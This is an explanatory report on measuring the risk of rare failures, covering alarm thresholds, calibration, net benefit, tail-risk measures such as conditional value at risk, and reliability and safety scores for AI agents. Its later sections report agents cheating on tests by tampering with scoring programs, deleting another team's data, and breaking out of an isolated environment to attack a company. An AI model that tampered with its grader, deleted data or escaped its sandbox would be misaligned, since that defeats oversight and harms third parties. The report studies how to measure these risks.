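A model is only worth using here if fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the cases it clears are hazardous. Among the cases this model clears, about 1 in 9,000 is hazardous. Flagging those cases as well would add $89.9 million in false-alarm costs but prevent $100 million in expected losses from misses, so the model does slightly worse than flagging everything. With the same specificity, it would do better than flagging everything if its miss rate were below 9 percent.

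A lower threshold could rescue it, provided that the model produces a risk score and not just a yes or no. How much this helps depends on how far the scores of hazardous and harmless cases overlap. Suppose that each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the curves are far enough apart for one threshold to give 90 percent sensitivity and specificity. Moving the threshold then has these effects:

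| Alarm when risk exceeds | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 92 | 4 | 99.9% | $921 million |
| 1 in 100 | 35 | 1,450 | 98.5% | $354 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 90.0% | $110 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 35,060 | 64.9% | $50 million |
| 0 (flag everything) | 0 | 99,900 | 0.1% | $100 million |

The cost-based threshold cuts the expected loss by more than half but lowers accuracy from 90 to 65 percent. A developer who tuned this model for accuracy would choose the first row, which has the highest expected loss.

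The $60 million saving depends on staff acting on three and a half times as many alarms. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore real ones. If the extra alarms made staff overlook about 6 percent of the hazards the model flagged, the saving would disappear.

### Calibration

The threshold formula works only if the model's risk estimates are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, about 1 percent of the cases given a 1 percent risk should turn out to be hazardous.

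Models can rank cases well and still give the wrong risks. In the ADNEX study, the predicted probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 patients had cancer. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives an extreme example in which all of a model's probabilities are divided by ten. The ranking of patients does not change, but a man with a 40 percent risk of aggressive prostate cancer would be told 4 percent and might refuse a biopsy. If the screening model's risks were ten times too low, an operator who set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 would in effect be using 1 in 1,000, and would lose $110 million a year instead of $50 million.

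The usual check is a calibration plot. Testers sort cases by stated risk, divide them into perhaps ten groups, and compare the average stated risk in each group with the share of cases that were hazardous. For rare hazards, the groups that matter most contain almost no events. At the best threshold in the table, the model clears about 65,000 cases a year, with an average of 1.5 hazards among them. The chance of a year with none is 23 percent, and it would still be about 5 percent if the true risk in these cases were twice the stated risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite an early rule of thumb that a validation study should include at least 100 to 200 events. The screening model's cases include 100 hazards a year in total, most of them with stated risks well above the threshold.

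If a model ranks cases well but states the wrong risks, testers can recalibrate it by fitting a curve that converts its scores into observed frequencies. They can also ignore the probabilities and pick the threshold that minimizes the total harm from errors on the test data. For ADNEX, with a missed cancer counted as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, that threshold was 6 percent rather than the theoretical 10 percent, as expected from a model that understates risk. Both methods need enough hazardous cases near the threshold, so neither solves the problem that such cases are rare.

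### Net benefit

Net benefit puts hits and false alarms on one scale. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For a threshold t,

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − false alarm rate × (1 − base rate) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The fraction t ÷ (1 − t) is the cost of a false alarm as a share of the cost of a miss. In the running example it is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 false alarms cancel out one hit. Over 100,000 cases, the calculation is:

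| Rule | Hits | False alarms ÷ 10,000 | Net benefit, in hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 percent sensitivity and specificity | 90 | 1.0 | 89.0 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| Alarm above 1 in 10,000 | 98.5 | 3.5 | 95.0 |

Each unit of net benefit is worth as much as catching one more hazard with no extra false alarms, which is $10 million in this example. Net benefit gives the same ranking as expected loss but requires only the ratio of the cost of a missed hazard to the cost of a false alarm. That suits medicine, where a doctor may know how many unnecessary biopsies to accept for one early diagnosis without putting a price on either.

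A model has to have a higher net benefit than two simple rules, intervening for everyone and intervening for no one. At the 10 percent threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every patient advanced surgery. This small difference is equivalent to avoiding about 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 patients without missing any more cancers.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, so readers with different priorities can each see which option is best at their own threshold. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of prostate biopsies in which 10 percent of the men have aggressive cancer. Using a prediction model has the highest net benefit unless the threshold is below 2 or 3 percent, where a biopsy for every man is better. They consider such a low threshold unreasonable for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis, but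 plausible for a skin biopsy. In the running example, a missed hazard is so harmful that the operator would choose a low threshold, as the most worried patients would.

### Cost curves

A cost curve shows how a model's expected cost changes when the base rate or the prices change. The horizontal axis combines both in one number:

x = base rate × C_miss ÷ (base rate × C_miss + (1 − base rate) × C_false alarm)

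The vertical axis is the expected cost as a share of what it would cost to get every case wrong:

normalised cost = x × miss rate + (1 − x) × false alarm rate

At a fixed threshold, a model's normalised cost plotted against x is a straight line. In *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, Drummond and Holte compare each model with a trivial classifier that gives every case the same answer, whichever has the lower expected cost. The trivial classifier's normalised cost is the smaller of x and 1 − x.

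For the running example x is 0.91, because a randomly chosen case carries an expected $10,000 in possible misses and $999 in possible false alarms. The trivial classifier that flags everything has a normalised cost of 0.091. The model with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity has a normalised cost of 0.1 at every x, so it is worth using only when x is between 0.1 and 0.9. At these dollar costs, that range corresponds to a base rate between about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 1,100. The operator should flag everything if hazards are more common than that, and never raise an alarm if they are rarer.

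Drummond and Holte show that even the best possible classifier gains little over the trivial one when x is close to 0 or 1. Their example uses the same kind of overlapping bell curves as the threshold table above. A classifier that removes 80 percent of the trivial classifier's cost when x is 0.5 removes only about half when one side outweighs the other by 10 to 1, and about a quarter at 50 to 1. The running example is at 10 to 1, and its best threshold also saves about half, reducing the loss from $100 million to $50 million.

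Harmless cases outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1 in the example, but the high cost of a miss outweighs this imbalance. Drummond and Holte conclude that learning algorithms can do little about rare events unless misses have such a high cost. When they do, users have to tolerate many false alarms, even if they dislike them. The analysis assumes that three errors cost three times as much as one, which is false if the alarms overwhelm the staff.

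### F1 and other summary scores

Four other scores are common in reports on models for rare events:

- F1 is 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). It is high only when sensitivity and precision are both high, and it ignores correct negatives.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between alarms and hazards. It is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance.
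- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random hazardous case gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUC does not depend on any one of them.

Here is how they change when hazards become rarer but the model, with its two bell curves and 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, stays the same:

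| Base rate | Precision | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.965 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.965 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.018 | 0.084 | 0.90 | 0.965 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.90 | 0.965 |

Minus and colleagues found the same pattern in their data on suicide attempts. When the event rate rose from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent, the AUC of one type of model stayed at 0.87, while F1 among the 5 percent of visits with the highest risk scores rose from 0.09 to 0.27. F1 scores are therefore not comparable across populations with different base rates.

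A developer who picks the threshold that maximises one of these scores also accepts the price it implies for a miss. With false alarms at $1,000 each, the bell-curve model gives these results:

| Threshold chosen to maximise | Alarm when risk exceeds | Implied cost of a miss | Misses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | $1,000 | 92 | $921 million |
| MCC | 19% | $4,200 | 80 | $803 million |
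| F1 | 13.5% | $6,400 | 75 | $754 million |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.1% | $1 million | 10 | $110 million |

The true average cost of a missed hazard is $10 million. Balanced accuracy comes closest to this figure, but only because the cost it implies rises as hazards become rarer. That implied cost would be right at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and too high at lower base rates.

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, studied how the best thresholds change as the base rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. He drew scores between 0 and 1 from fixed distributions. In the harder of his two settings, the threshold that maximises F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.99 as events became rarer, and the one for MCC moved almost identically. Choosing a threshold by either measure therefore pushes a model towards never raising an alarm. His algebraic proof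 for F1 uses a formula that omits misses, but the conclusion also follows from the correct formula. In the bell-curve model, the best threshold for F1 misses 53 percent of hazards at a base rate of 1 in 100, 75 percent at 1 in 1,000 and 89 percent at 1 in 10,000.

His claim that the AUC drifts towards 1 is less convincing. The score distributions were the same at every base rate, so the true AUC could not have changed. Each sample also had only about 20 events, and Minus and colleagues found that errors in the AUC depend on the number of events and almost vanish at around 1,000. The AUC has a different weakness because it covers every threshold, including many that no operator would use. Van Calster and colleagues defend it as a measure of how well a model ranks cases, but say that no AUC is high enough to prove a model useful.

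Nikolopoulos proposes a replacement:

score = sensitivity ÷ (α × false alarm rate + 1 − α)

The institution chooses α, between 0 and 1, to express how much it minds false alarms. The best threshold then stays the same however rare the event is. This is desirable only if a miss costs more as hazards become rarer, which he argues is true of financial crises and some engineering failures. If a miss always costs $10 million, an operator should raise fewer alarms when hazards are rarer. In the running example, an α of about 0.095 gives the threshold with the lowest expected loss. Finding that α requires the costs and the base rate, and anyone who has those can calculate the expected loss directly.

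### When nobody can put a price on a catastrophe

An operator who uses any alarm threshold has already accepted a price for a miss, though many people would object that no sum of money can stand for deaths or irreversible damage and that a threshold based on such a sum is arbitrary. Someone who raises an alarm only when the risk is above 1 in 1,000 is treating a miss as no worse than 999 false alarms, or about $1 million, and therefore a catastrophe as costing about $10 million. Vickers and colleagues similarly argue that a model cannot guide a decision if nobody can say whether a 40 percent risk is high or low.

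A rough estimate of what a catastrophe costs can be enough to choose a threshold. Among the last three rules in the threshold table, an alarm at 1 in 10,000 is the cheapest if a catastrophe costs between about $29 million and $440 million. Below that range the 1 in 1,000 threshold is cheapest, and above it flagging everything is. People who disagree about the value of a life or an ecosystem may therefore still agree on the threshold.

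Flores and colleagues turn this idea into a score by averaging a model's losses over a plausible range of cost ratios. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome (1 for a hazard, 0 otherwise), averages over all possible ratios. But it weights them equally, so thresholds below 1 in 1,000 get only a thousandth of the total weight. With the narrower score, an operator of the screening model could average only over thresholds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

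An operator can also set a limit on misses and then choose the threshold that meets it with the fewest false alarms. If the bell-curve model may miss at most 1 hazard in 100, it would raise about 40,600 false alarms a year and have an expected loss of $51 million, close to the minimum. Regulators and the public may find such a limit easier to understand and check than a cost ratio.

Van Calster and colleagues argue against a fixed minimum sensitivity because the decision threshold needed to meet it depends on the base rate and the model's specificity. In the running example, the 1 percent limit on the miss rate implies that avoiding one more miss is worth about $14.5 million. If hazards were ten times rarer, the same limit would imply about $145 million, even though each miss would do the same harm. A limit on the expected number of catastrophes per year avoids this problem because it permits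 a higher miss rate when hazards are rarer.

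## Which measures describe the worst outcomes?

An expected loss is an average over good and bad years, so two systems can have the same expected loss even though only one of them could ruin its operator. Conditional value at risk shows the difference by averaging losses over only the worst years, such as the worst 1 percent. A loss exceedance curve gives more detail by plotting the chance of losing more than any given amount. Both require an estimate of how much harm each failure does, which many tests of AI agents leave out.

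### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Suppose System A loses $1 million every year, while System B loses $1 billion in one year out of 1,000 and nothing in the others. Both have an expected loss of $1 million a year. System B never loses that amount in any year, and the standard deviation of its yearly loss is about $32 million. A company with $100 million could run System A for decades, but the first bad year of System B would bankrupt it.

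Banks often describe large losses by value at risk. At the 99 percent level, this is the smallest amount that losses exceed in no more than 1 percent of years. It is $1 million for System A and zero for System B, because System B loses money in only 0.1 percent of years. A manager who relied on this measure would choose System B.

*Expected Shortfall* describes value at risk as the smallest loss in the worst share of cases, and proposes using the average loss in those cases instead. This average is the conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall. Of every 1,000 years of System B, the worst 10 contain one loss of $1 billion and nine losses of zero, so its conditional value at risk at the 99 percent level is $100 million. For System A both measures are $1 million at every level. For System B they depend heavily on the level:

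| Level | Worst share of years | System B: value at risk | System B: conditional value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0 | $10 million |
| 99% | 1% | 0 | $100 million |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0 | $1 billion |
| 99.95% | 0.05% | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The exact definition matters for a system like this. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compare several definitions that agree when losses vary continuously but can differ when the distribution has jumps. At the 99 percent level, averaging only the losses greater than System B's value at risk gives $1 billion. Averaging all losses at least as large as its value at risk gives $1 million, because the value at risk is zero and the average therefore includes every year. Averaging the worst 1 percent of years gives $100 million. Anyone given such a figure by a vendor should ask how it was calculated.

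Another flaw of value at risk is that the figure for several systems together can be greater than the sum of their separate figures. If a company runs 11 independent copies of System B, each has a value at risk of zero, but the chance that at least one loses $1 billion in a given year is 1.1 percent, so their combined value at risk is $1 billion. A committee that used this measure to approve the copies one at a time would see no risk in any of them. Their combined conditional value at risk is about $1.01 billion, less than the sum of the separate figures, $1.1 billion.

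Conditional value at risk also reveals the effect of clustered failures. The screening model could average 1 catastrophe a year in any of these three ways:

| | Independent failures | Twice the variance | One flawed year in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $110 million | $110 million | $110 million |
| Value at risk, 99% | $410 million | $610 million | $1,010 million |
| Conditional value at risk, 99% | $453 million | $766 million | $1,010 million |

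An operator with $500 million in reserve could pay for the average loss in the worst 1 percent of years if failures were independent, but not in the cases shown in the other two columns.

### Exceedance curves and return periods

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as a "set of triplets," each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, treats the expected value as one of several measures that an analyst can calculate from such a set. Systems A and B have different sets of triplets but the same expected value.

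A loss exceedance curve summarises the list by giving, for each amount, the probability that the yearly loss will be greater. System A's curve stays at 100 percent up to $1 million and then drops to zero, while System B's stays at 0.1 percent up to $1 billion. The area under each curve is the expected loss, and the value at risk at the 99 percent level is the smallest loss at which the curve is at or below 1 percent. Operators can also look up the probability of exceeding the loss that matters most to them. For example, an operator who would go bankrupt after losing more than $300 million faces an 8 percent chance of bankruptcy each year with the screening model, if failures are independent.

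Engineers often convert the yearly probability into a return period, which is 1 divided by that probability. System B's $1 billion loss has a return period of 1,000 years. Such a loss could still happen much sooner, and the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is about 3 percent.

An average frequency can also mislead when the risk changes with age. Cox, in *Some limitations of frequency as a component of risk*, argues that the less frequent of two equally severe risks is not necessarily preferable. Suppose one component always fails in its eighth year, and another has a constant 5 percent chance of failing each year, or about one failure every 20 years. If the operator replaces both after five years, the first never fails in service, while the second has a 23 percent chance of failing.

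### Frequency-severity charts

Industrial safety analysts often measure severity in deaths. An F-N curve plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N, usually with logarithmic scales on both axes so that small and large accidents fit on one chart. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 presented the risk from nuclear power plants in a similar way.

A regulator can draw a limit on the chart and reject any plant whose curve rises above it. The slope of the limit reflects how much the regulator dislikes large accidents. A slope of −1 allows accidents that kill at least 100 people to happen a tenth as often as those that kill at least 10, while a slope of −2 allows them only a hundredth as often, which is stricter than a limit based on expected deaths would be.

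A risk matrix is a coarser chart that divides frequency and severity into a few bands each and colours the resulting cells by priority. Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, calls such matrices ineffective and objects to their use for AI, where engineers already work with quantitative measures. He quotes Cox's criterion of weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top category to be greater than every risk in the bottom one. Even a matrix that meets this criterion can put very different risks in the same cell. If one cell covers losses above $100 million that happen less than once a century, it includes both System B and a system that loses $100 billion once every 200 years. The second system's expected loss is $500 million a year, 500 times System B's.

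### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

AI researchers have begun to borrow from this tradition. Rabanser and colleagues reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control, and derived 12 measures for AI agents:

| Group | What each measure captures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; similar mix of actions; similar order of actions; similar cost and time |
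| Robustness | Performance when tools fail, when data formats change and when the user rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate; whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures; the Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; how mild the violations are when they happen |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. From τ-bench, they used 26 airline customer-service tasks after dropping 24 that contained errors. They ran every task five times under normal conditions. They also tried five rewordings of each instruction, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent. Agents rated their own confidence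 after finishing, and a language model checked for rule violations.

Consistency is separate from success by design. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, while one that fails all five scores 1, the maximum.

The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer-service tasks are more structured, which makes consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks allow more kinds of failure.

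The agents' stated confidence became noticeably better calibrated, especially in Claude models. Their ability to tell their own successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The ability to tell successes from failures matters more to someone deciding which outputs to check. An agent that states 90 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 90 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help identify the failures.

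Recent models also broke rules much less often. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. These results come from only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each, and the language model that judged violations can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

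### Two agents with the same safety score

Written as a formula, Rabanser and colleagues' safety score is

safety score = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

They leave this safety score out of the overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1 percent could still have a high average. They recommend treating any fall in safety as a breach of a hard limit, regardless of the other measures.

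But the safety score is itself an average, so it has the same problem. Here are two hypothetical agents, one with rare severe violations and one with frequent mild ones:

| | Rare and severe | Frequent and mild |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 1% | 4% |
| Severity of each violation | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Safety score | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Runs with severity of 1.0 | 1% | 0% |
| Average severity in the worst 1% of runs | 1.0 | 0.25 |

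If a mild violation costs $1,000 and a severe one costs $100 million, as in the running example, 10,000 runs would cause $10 billion in harm with the first agent and $400,000 with the second.

The severity scale also has a ceiling, so an agent that exposes one customer's records and an agent that exposes a million customers' records could both receive 1.0. Only the most severe violation in a run counts, so ten equally serious violations score the same as one.

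Publishing the two parts of the score separately, as Rabanser and colleagues also do, is enough to tell these two agents apart. It would not solve the problem of the ceiling, and an average severity can still combine many mild violations with a few disasters. A tester should therefore report the following beside the score:

- The number of runs, and how many had violations at each severity level.
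- A description of the worst violation, with its harm in dollars, people affected or time to recover, so that the scale has no maximum.
- The average harm in the worst 1 percent of runs, if there are enough runs to estimate it.

Pan and colleagues similarly call for benchmarks that report tails and severity instead of averages.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents and uses a language model to sort them by severity of harm. About 79 percent were negligible or minor, 17 percent were significant, and 121 reports, or 3.4 percent, described irreversible or critical harm. The 3.4 percent is a share of reported incidents, not a rate per task, because users chose what to report and nobody knows how many tasks the agents attempted.

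For severe harms that have not yet happened, testers have to construct scenarios and estimate their cost. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards) by how much capability they unlock, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use.

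### Cheating rates without severity

A tracker that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 shows why a rate is not enough. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores them. The result for each of the 20 models is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports some of the rates:

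| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The smaller differences in the table are uncertain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

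Even so, the table cannot be used to rank the models by catastrophic risk, because it counts every kind of cheating the same. In one of the test's scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A cheating rate would count each incident as one run with cheating.

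In 100,000 tasks like those in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 800 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 62,800 times. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of Astra's cheats led to a catastrophe, but only 1 in 100,000 of Flash's did (both figures are invented). Astra would then cause 0.8 expected catastrophes and Flash 0.63. Astra would cause more expected catastrophes than Flash whenever its cheats were more than about 79 times as likely to lead to one.

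Severity could well differ between models, because a more capable agent can do more damage and users are likely to trust it with more access. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the UK AI Security Institute's warning that harm could grow with capability even at a constant cheating rate, since stronger models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect.

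A high rate of harmless cheating may still be a warning sign. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such a model will cause more trouble where the stakes are higher. There is some evidence for this in research that Anthropic published in August 2026, where models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A buyer can therefore reasonably avoid a model because it cheats 63 percent of the time, but a 0.8 percent rate is not an estimate of catastrophic risk.

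The average over scenarios also doesn't show whether cheating is concentrated in a few of them. An agent that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has the same 4 percent average rate as an agent with a 4 percent chance of cheating in every scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so buyers can check for such concentration.

### When the average itself is unstable

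All the calculations so far assume that the average harm per failure is known. If losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are much more common than a bell curve would predict, this average is hard to estimate. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (smallest loss ÷ x)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If the smallest loss is $1 million, the results are:

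| α | Average loss | Share of all losses from the worst 1% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | 5% |
| 2 | $2 million | 10% |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 22% |
| 1.1 | $11 million | 66% |
| 1 or less | infinite | cannot be calculated |

Suppose α is 1.1 and an operator has records of 100 failures. The worst 1 in 1,000 failures account for more than half of all losses, but there is a 90 percent chance that the records include none of them. If so, the average recorded loss will be about $5 million, less than half the true average. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, it will be about $67 million. The operator will therefore usually underestimate the risk, and may greatly overestimate it after a single disaster.

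Real losses have an upper limit, since a company has limited assets and there are only so many people to harm. But if α is 1 or less, the average loss depends mostly on that limit, and failures of ordinary size provide almost no information about it.

Conditional value at risk is also an average, so it has the same weakness. With an α of 1.1, it is 11 times the value at risk, and most of it comes from losses that few data sets contain. Value at risk is then easier to estimate from data, but it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are.

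In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) concludes that when the tail is long, researchers should try to bound the worst outcomes instead of improving the average. If a model scores 99.9 percent, he considers the 0.1 percent of cases it gets wrong more informative than the score. He accepts that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might encounter. An operator may therefore have more success limiting the harm directly than estimating the tail of an unlimited loss. For example, the operator could cap the payments an agent can make.

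### Should a decision-maker be risk-neutral?

A risk-neutral person cares only about the expected loss, so they are indifferent between Systems A and B. A risk-averse person prefers System A and would pay extra to avoid the chance of losing $1 billion.

The argument for risk neutrality is strongest when a decision-maker faces many independent risks, because gains and losses then tend to average out. An insurer that covered 10,000 independent copies of System B would expect to pay $10 billion a year, with a standard deviation of about $3.2 billion, or about a third of the expected payment. For a single copy, the standard deviation is 32 times the expected loss. A moral argument for risk neutrality is that a death in a disaster matters as much as a death in a small accident, so a regulator should minimise the total number of deaths.

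Critics reply that some losses cannot average out. A bankrupt company or a destroyed city does not get the remaining 999 years to recover. Pooling also does not help if all 10,000 copies have the same flaw and fail in the same year. Probe International's *Probability Times Consequence* (1986), an essay from a campaign group, argues against the idea that probability and consequence are interchangeable at any scale and that anyone who disagrees is irrational. The essay offers little evidence about which attitude leads to better decisions.

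How much risk aversion makes sense depends on how much the decision-maker can afford to lose. Economists often assume that people value each doubling of their wealth equally. Under that assumption, an organisation with $10 billion would pay up to $1.05 million a year to get rid of System B, slightly more than the expected loss. An organisation with $1.1 billion would pay up to $2.6 million a year.

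An operator that cannot pay for a catastrophe has the opposite incentive. A company with $50 million can lose at most that amount in System B's bad year, so its own expected loss is only $50,000 a year, while System A would cost it $1 million every year. If it considered only its own money, it would choose System B and leave other people to bear up to $950 million of the damage. A regulator should therefore look at the total loss, including harm to people outside the company.

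Minimising conditional value at risk alone would be the opposite mistake. At the 99 percent level, a system that lost $99 million every year would seem slightly better than System B, although its expected loss is 99 times as high. A better rule is to set a limit on conditional value at risk and choose the system with the lowest expected loss among those that meet it. A limit of $50 million at the 99 percent level would rule out System B but not System A.

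## What failure rate is low enough, and how much testing would show it?

An operator can start from a tolerable number of catastrophes and work out how rarely the model may fail. To keep catastrophes to one every 1,000 years, the screening model could miss at most 1 hazard in 10,000. To show that it meets this target, testers would need to run it on about 30,000 hazardous cases without a miss. A less demanding standard is that the model do less harm than whatever it replaces. A few years of heavy use can provide enough data to show this for common accidents, but showing it for the rarest and worst ones takes far more.

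### Working backwards from a tolerable risk

Rearranging the formula for expected catastrophes gives

highest tolerable miss rate = tolerable catastrophes per year ÷ (cases × base rate × chance that a miss becomes a catastrophe)

A limit of one catastrophe in 1,000 years is 0.001 a year, so the highest acceptable miss rate in the running example is 0.001 ÷ (100,000 × 0.001 × 0.1) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The 90 percent model misses 1 in 10, which is 1,000 times that rate.

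The acceptable miss rate depends on how many operators share the limit. If 1,000 operators run the same model and each accepts one catastrophe in 1,000 years, they will have about one a year between them. A regulator who wanted no more than one in 1,000 years across all of them would need a miss rate of 1 in 10 million.

A lower alarm threshold could meet the single operator's target, but the bell-curve version of the model would have to flag about 88 percent of harmless cases, and those false alarms would cost about $88 million a year. The cheapest threshold costs $50 million a year in total, including the catastrophes. The lower threshold would be the cheapest only if a catastrophe cost about $5 billion instead of $100 million.

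It may be easier to change another factor in the formula. If a safeguard downstream of the model let only 1 miss in 1,000 become a catastrophe, a miss rate of 1 in 100 would be enough.

The National Academies define tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, so no calculation can settle it. They say that engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to work it out together. The same aircraft can have one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military service. A limit that is too high makes people less safe, while one that is too low can block useful innovations.

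### Failures per demand and per hour

Safety engineers measure the reliability of an emergency shutdown valve by its failure probability per demand, the chance that it fails when needed. For equipment that works continuously, such as a flight control system, they count dangerous failures per hour. In the running example, each hazardous case is a demand, so the miss rate is a failure probability per demand.

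Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a manufacturer's help page, does the backward calculation by dividing the tolerable rate of hazardous events by the rate of demands, which gives the tolerable failure probability. The operator can tolerate 0.01 misses a year, since one miss in ten becomes a catastrophe, and there are 100 demands a year, so the tolerable failure probability is again 1 in 10,000.

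IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
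| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Each band excludes its upper limit, so a SIL 1 function must have a failure probability below 1 in 10, as the table from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, shows. A model that misses exactly 1 hazard in 10 therefore falls just short of the lowest level. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below 1 in 100,000, which is stricter than the standard's per-demand band.

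The 90 percent model does much worse on the hourly scale, the one that applies to it. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* explains that the per-demand figures are for functions that act only when required, and the standard limits them to functions needed no more than once a year. About 100 hazards a year reach the screening model. If it runs around the clock, its 10 misses a year average about one every 880 hours, a rate more than 100 times the SIL 1 limit.

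A model that met the target of 1 miss in 10,000 would be in the SIL 3 band per demand but only in the SIL 1 band per hour, because it faces hazards 100 times as often as a function needed once a year. A buyer who hears that a system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 therefore also needs to know how often those demands occur.

A system needs more than a low failure rate to qualify for a safety integrity level (SIL). The National Academies note that higher levels usually require more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter limits on design and operation. They suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights and SIL 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls.

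### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This applies to each failure condition, meaning one particular way in which an aircraft's systems can fail, and not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators arrived at such a small number:

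1. Aircraft systems were thought to cause about 10 percent of accidents, or four accidents per 10 million flight hours.
2. To improve on this, regulators set an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems combined.
3. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the objective equally between them gives one per billion hours for each.

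The figure of 100 is an assumption, so an aircraft with 1,000 such conditions could meet the target for each and still have ten times the intended accident rate.

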